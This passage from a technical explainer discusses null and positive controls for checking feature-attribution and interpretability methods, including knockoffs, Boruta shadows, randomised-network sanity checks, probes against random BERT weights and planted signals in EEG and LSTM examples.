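The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 retrained networks are just enough to get below 0.05.

If shuffled LSTMs also had 70% of their top features in the last ten steps, the 2019 result would reflect a position bias and would not be evidence about rest. If they had only 30% there, the real network would have learned something that raised the importance of the rest period, and lingering task signal would be a plausible cause. If a network had learned to ignore rest and its map reflected this, it should score clearly below its shuffled versions, so a network that only matches them does not pass.

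### Decoy features

Another approach adds decoy inputs that are useless by construction and keeps only the real inputs that score higher than the decoys. The simplest decoy is a random probe, a column of random numbers. One probe is a weak standard when there are many inputs, because about half of all irrelevant inputs would beat it by chance.

Boruta, a feature-selection algorithm, applies a stricter test. It makes a "shadow" of every input by shuffling that input's values across examples, trains a random forest (a large set of decision trees) on the inputs and shadows together, and records which inputs have higher importance scores than the highest-scoring shadow. It repeats this many times and keeps the inputs that outscore the best shadow more often than expected by chance.

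Shuffling an input keeps its range of values but destroys its correlation with the other inputs. A useless reading next to an informative one may score well because the two are similar. Its shuffled copy, or shadow, lacks that similarity, so the useless reading may outscore every shadow.

Knockoffs are decoys designed to avoid this problem. They have to meet two conditions:

- Exchangeability: swapping any set of inputs with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all inputs and knockoffs unchanged.
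- No extra information: once the real inputs are known, the knockoffs say nothing more about the label.

The analyst fits one model to the inputs and knockoffs together and computes W for each input, its importance minus its knockoff's importance. An irrelevant input is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of inputs with W below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant inputs have W above t. The analyst chooses the smallest t for which

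(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and keeps the inputs with W of at least t. This controls the false discovery rate, the average proportion of irrelevant inputs among those kept, at q.

"Irrelevant" here means conditionally irrelevant, so the method would be right to keep a suppressor variable.

### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to a small language model, Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here one of 32,768. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features and tested which helped to tell positive from negative film reviews in 4,096 sentences.

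With q set to 10%, the procedure kept 129 features with W of at least 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had W of −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee depends on how closely the knockoffs resemble the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but sparse features are usually zero and occasionally large. A normal distribution can match their averages and correlations but not this shape, so the features and knockoffs may not be exchangeable. The results also come from a single random seed, and a new draw of knockoffs might lead to a different set of selected features.

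Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the tested features carry no signal relevant to the task. This goes too far, because a feature with a weak signal can miss the threshold. The paper also describes features with strongly negative W as misleading, but irrelevant features should have negative W about half the time, and the method relies on this to estimate its errors.

### A rest period is not a knockoff

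A rest period does not qualify as a decoy, so scoring below rest is not enough reason to ignore a task reading. Rest and task readings differ in size and timing, so swapping them produces an obviously altered recording. Rest also fails the second condition if it serves as a baseline, because it then adds information about the label even when the task readings are known.

A threshold set from rest readings can be far too low for task readings. Suppose irrelevant task readings get random scores with a standard deviation of 1. Rest readings are a third as large, so gradient times input gives them random scores with a standard deviation of 1/3. Only 5% of rest readings would exceed a threshold of 0.65 in absolute score, but 51% of the irrelevant task readings would exceed it. A method that exaggerates the end of a recording would instead make the threshold too high and hide real task signals.

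Quiet periods may not be comparable with each other. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (Le, Blackiston and colleagues, 2026) studied xenobots, small swimming clumps of frog cells, using 155 old recordings in which each bot received one electrical pulse. There were no recordings without a pulse, so the researchers considered placing fake pulses in the quiet period before the real one to learn how much a bot's behaviour changes without a pulse.

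A well-calibrated test should flag 5% of fake pulses. A test based on each bot's own earlier behaviour flagged 21–23% in each direction, and standard event studies, which compare behaviour before and after an event, flagged 27–62%. The bots' behaviour drifted over tens of minutes, so behaviour in one quiet period didn't reliably predict behaviour in the next. Averaging over longer windows didn't help, and the correlation between neighbouring windows fell from 0.96 for three-minute windows to 0.85 for ten-minute ones.

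Le and colleagues abandoned the fake pulses and limited their claims to differences between short and long pulses. They also decided against using the shortest pulses as a substitute for no pulse, because those recordings had longer quiet periods and faster bots.

Brain signals drift too, so a tester should check a control-segment test in the same way. The tester could take long resting recordings, label an arbitrary ten-step stretch of each "rest" and the remainder "task", and run the whole analysis many times. If the result for the pretend rest is significant in far more than 5% of runs, the test's threshold is wrong.

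Randomisation can provide the exchangeability that natural quiet periods lack. Sopasakis and Sopasakis (2026), in *Testing the limits of past-adapted explanations by post-endpoint randomisation*, propose an EEG experiment in which a computer records a measurement of brain activity and only then draws a random delay until the next event. The delay did not exist when the computer recorded the measurement, so the two should be unrelated if past information explains the measurement. An association could come from faulty preprocessing or from dropping trials selectively after the draw, and the proposal includes checks for both. Placing rest segments at random has a similar advantage because the tester knows how the positions arose.

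### A random control that was not noise

Random scores can also contain a pattern. Smytzek and Zeller (2026), in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, tried to find the faulty lines in 310 buggy Python programs. Standard formulas rank lines by how often each line runs in failing and passing tests. The researchers trained a random forest to tell failing from passing runs using details such as variable values, then used the importance of those details to adjust the ranking. Their preregistered plan included a control that replaced the learned importances with random numbers.

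| Importances used | A faulty line ranked first |
|---|---|
| None (standard formulas) | 15.3% |
| Learned by the forest | 16.1% |
| Random | 17.3% |
| Learned, but shuffled among features | 14.3% |
| Highest possible weight on the faulty lines | 49.4% |

The random numbers did slightly better than the learned importances. But each line's weight was the highest importance among the features linked to it, and the highest of many random numbers tends to be larger than the highest of a few. With random numbers between 0 and 1, a line with one feature gets a weight of 0.5 on average, and a line with nine gets 0.9. In the median program, the rank correlation between a line's weight and its number of features was 0.97 for the random weights, compared with 0.38 for the learned ones. The "random" control therefore mostly reflected the number of features linked to each line, which could itself be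 related to where faults occur.

The researchers therefore added the shuffled control, which keeps the learned values but assigns them to the wrong features. This is a fairer comparison, though a line with many features still has more chances to receive a high value.

A control-segment test has the same problem if it scores each segment by its highest cell. Even with random scores, the highest would tend to fall in the 38-step task period rather than the 10-step rest period, because the task period contains more cells. Random maps should therefore be summarised in the same way as the real ones.

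The study also shows that the features a forest ranks highest can depend on the training run. In 72% of the programs only one test failed, which meant that many features separated the failing run from the others equally well and the forest's choice among them was almost arbitrary. Even among 42 programs with at least three failing and three passing runs, retraining the forest with a new seed gave a median overlap of just 0.04 between the two sets of top 20 features, where 1 means identical sets.

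### Randomising the network

The other common null leaves the input unchanged and removes what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, from the last layer back to the first, and compared the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. The maps should change in both cases, as in the later brain-scan benchmark by Thomas and colleagues.

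Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps after the weights were randomized. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. After several blocks of layers were randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute score was similar, but the correlation fell to about zero when the signs of the scores were included. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the image remains visible in the scores even when the gradient is meaningless. Quiet rest readings in a time series would similarly get low scores even from a random network.

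*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the weight test depends on the images. A trained and a random network may both respond to the main object in a typical photograph because there is little else in it. The paper uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains a separate network to identify each. The maps highlighted the object the network was trained to identify and looked clearly different from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed this version of the test.

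This is good evidence that the original failure was partly due to the images. Guided backpropagation may also have contributed, because a method can distinguish between two objects and still be insensitive to much of what the network has learned.

For the 2019 LSTM, a random network would set a very different baseline from 20.8%. In the one-number network from earlier, a typical starting value for the forget gate puts 96% of the gradient, and all of the top tenth of time steps, in the last ten steps. An untrained LSTM would probably have nearly all its top features there too. The trained LSTM's 70% is low by comparison, which may mean that training had moved some importance towards the task. The map could still be a poor guide to what the LSTM relies on, but much of its bias towards late steps may come from the network's design.

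### What the dead-salmon argument adds

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such null tests for all kinds of explanations. It cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders extracted apparently interpretable features from transformers with random weights.

Its own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative much better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network's activity still contains information about the input words in scrambled form, and words like "awful" are enough for a probe to do fairly well.

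For parts of speech, only the middle layers do better than the random networks. The paper warns that the other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already present in the words. Comparing against random networks measures only the information that training adds, not all the information in the network.

A third experiment used probes to predict a place's location from the representation of its name in another model, Pythia-160M. This time the null kept the model's learned word representations and randomised only the layers after them. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. This null tested whether the later layers added to what the word representations already contained, whereas randomising everything would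 have tested whether the model had learned anything about location at all.

The paper calls a null test "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations can beat the same null. It recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and say which alternatives remain. For attributions, it suggests testing how well the scores correlate with the effects of changing the input. This correlation would be a better statistic than the rest period's share of the importance, because a high share is correct if the model relies on the rest period.

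### Null models and null inputs

A randomised network tests whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned, while a control segment tests whether the explanation gives importance to a part of the input that doesn't matter. A method can pass either test and fail the other. For example, gradient saliency passed the randomisation tests but highlighted the null block in BlockMNIST.

Useless explanations can also pass. For the table, we assume that the model ignores a rest period at the end and uses a planted signal in the middle. An explanation passes the randomisation test if its map changes when we randomise the model's weights.

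| Explanation | Control segment | Randomised network | Planted signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All importance on the first time step | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| New random scores every time | Chance level | Pass | Fail |
| Almost zero everywhere | Pass, if the tester looks at absolute scores | Fail | Fail |
| Scores that match the model's reliance on each reading | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the planted signal, a positive control, exposes all three useless explanations.

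Scientists often try to describe a complicated system with a few variables, and a common requirement is that those variables predict their own future. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that an empty description can meet this requirement. The paper replaced every state of a system with zero. Because zero predicts zero perfectly, this description passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of a numerical error. It failed every time on a second test, which checked whether the description preserved chosen measurements of the original system.

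On 24 artificial systems with known answers, the two tests together rejected all 72 empty descriptions and accepted all 24 correct ones. When an algorithm estimated the correct description from data, the tests accepted only 17 of 24.

Like a planted signal, the second test checks whether an explanation gets something right as well as whether it avoids an error.

### Rejecting every null

The same paper describes a test that rejected all 16 null features, such as random directions, but still accepted many doubtful explanations. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two layers of each of two Pythia models and linked each feature to the next word that was most over-represented when the feature was active. They accepted the link if that word was more than four times as common as usual.

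They then took the 150 most strongly linked features from each layer and removed them from the model one at a time. If a link is real, removing the feature should harm predictions of the linked word more than other predictions. Of the 405 features they could evaluate, 45% met this standard, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity but different words. The links therefore carried real information, but this experiment did not provide support for over half of those evaluated.

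Some of those links may still be real, because the removal test can miss effects. As a positive control to check the test's sensitivity, the researchers removed directions that should strongly affect the chosen word. The test detected 90% of them in the smaller model. In the larger model, removing them often had the wrong effect, so the control failed and the test's sensitivity there is unknown.

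In the smaller model, 40% of the linked features passed the removal test. If the test also detects 90% of real features, about 44% of the links are real. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers chose the positive controls for their strong effect, and ordinary features are probably harder to detect. Switching features on where they are normally inactive supported 65% of the links across both models, which also suggests that the removal test missed some real links.

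### Positive controls in practice

As a positive control for the brain-scan test, the tester could add a small, slowly changing artificial signal to the rest period of the memory recordings only. The tester then retrains the network, confirms that removing the signal lowers accuracy, and checks whether the rest period's importance goes up. The rest period stays in the same place, so a position bias affects the maps in much the same way with and without the signal.

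The signal shouldn't be too easy to use. Smytzek and Zeller had planned to add a feature that separated failing from passing runs perfectly, but it took importance away from the real features and often received none itself, perhaps because other features separated the runs just as well. They replaced it with a control, reported in the last row of their table, that gave the faulty lines the highest possible weight. The large improvement shows that the later steps of their method could use good importances, but not that the forest could have learned them, because this control skips the forest's training.

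The strength of the planted signal also determines what a pass means. For their EEG proposal, Sopasakis and Sopasakis insert effects of known size into simulated data and measure how often the analysis still reports no effect, which they call the false-adequacy rate. A null result then counts as evidence only against effects large enough to keep that rate below a limit set in advance. In their simulations, the smallest such effect was 15 microvolts per second with one statistical method and 30 with another. They have not yet run the experiment on people, so the figures for real EEG may differ.

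The same calculation works for a control segment. Suppose a tester trains ten networks, the rest period's average share has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the tester accepts anything below 10%. If the true share were 15%, the segment would still pass 16% of the time. The chance of passing would fall to 5% only if the true share were about 18%. A pass is therefore good evidence against a share of 18% or more, but weak evidence against 15%. The tester would need about 27 networks to reduce the chance of passing at 15% to the same 5%.
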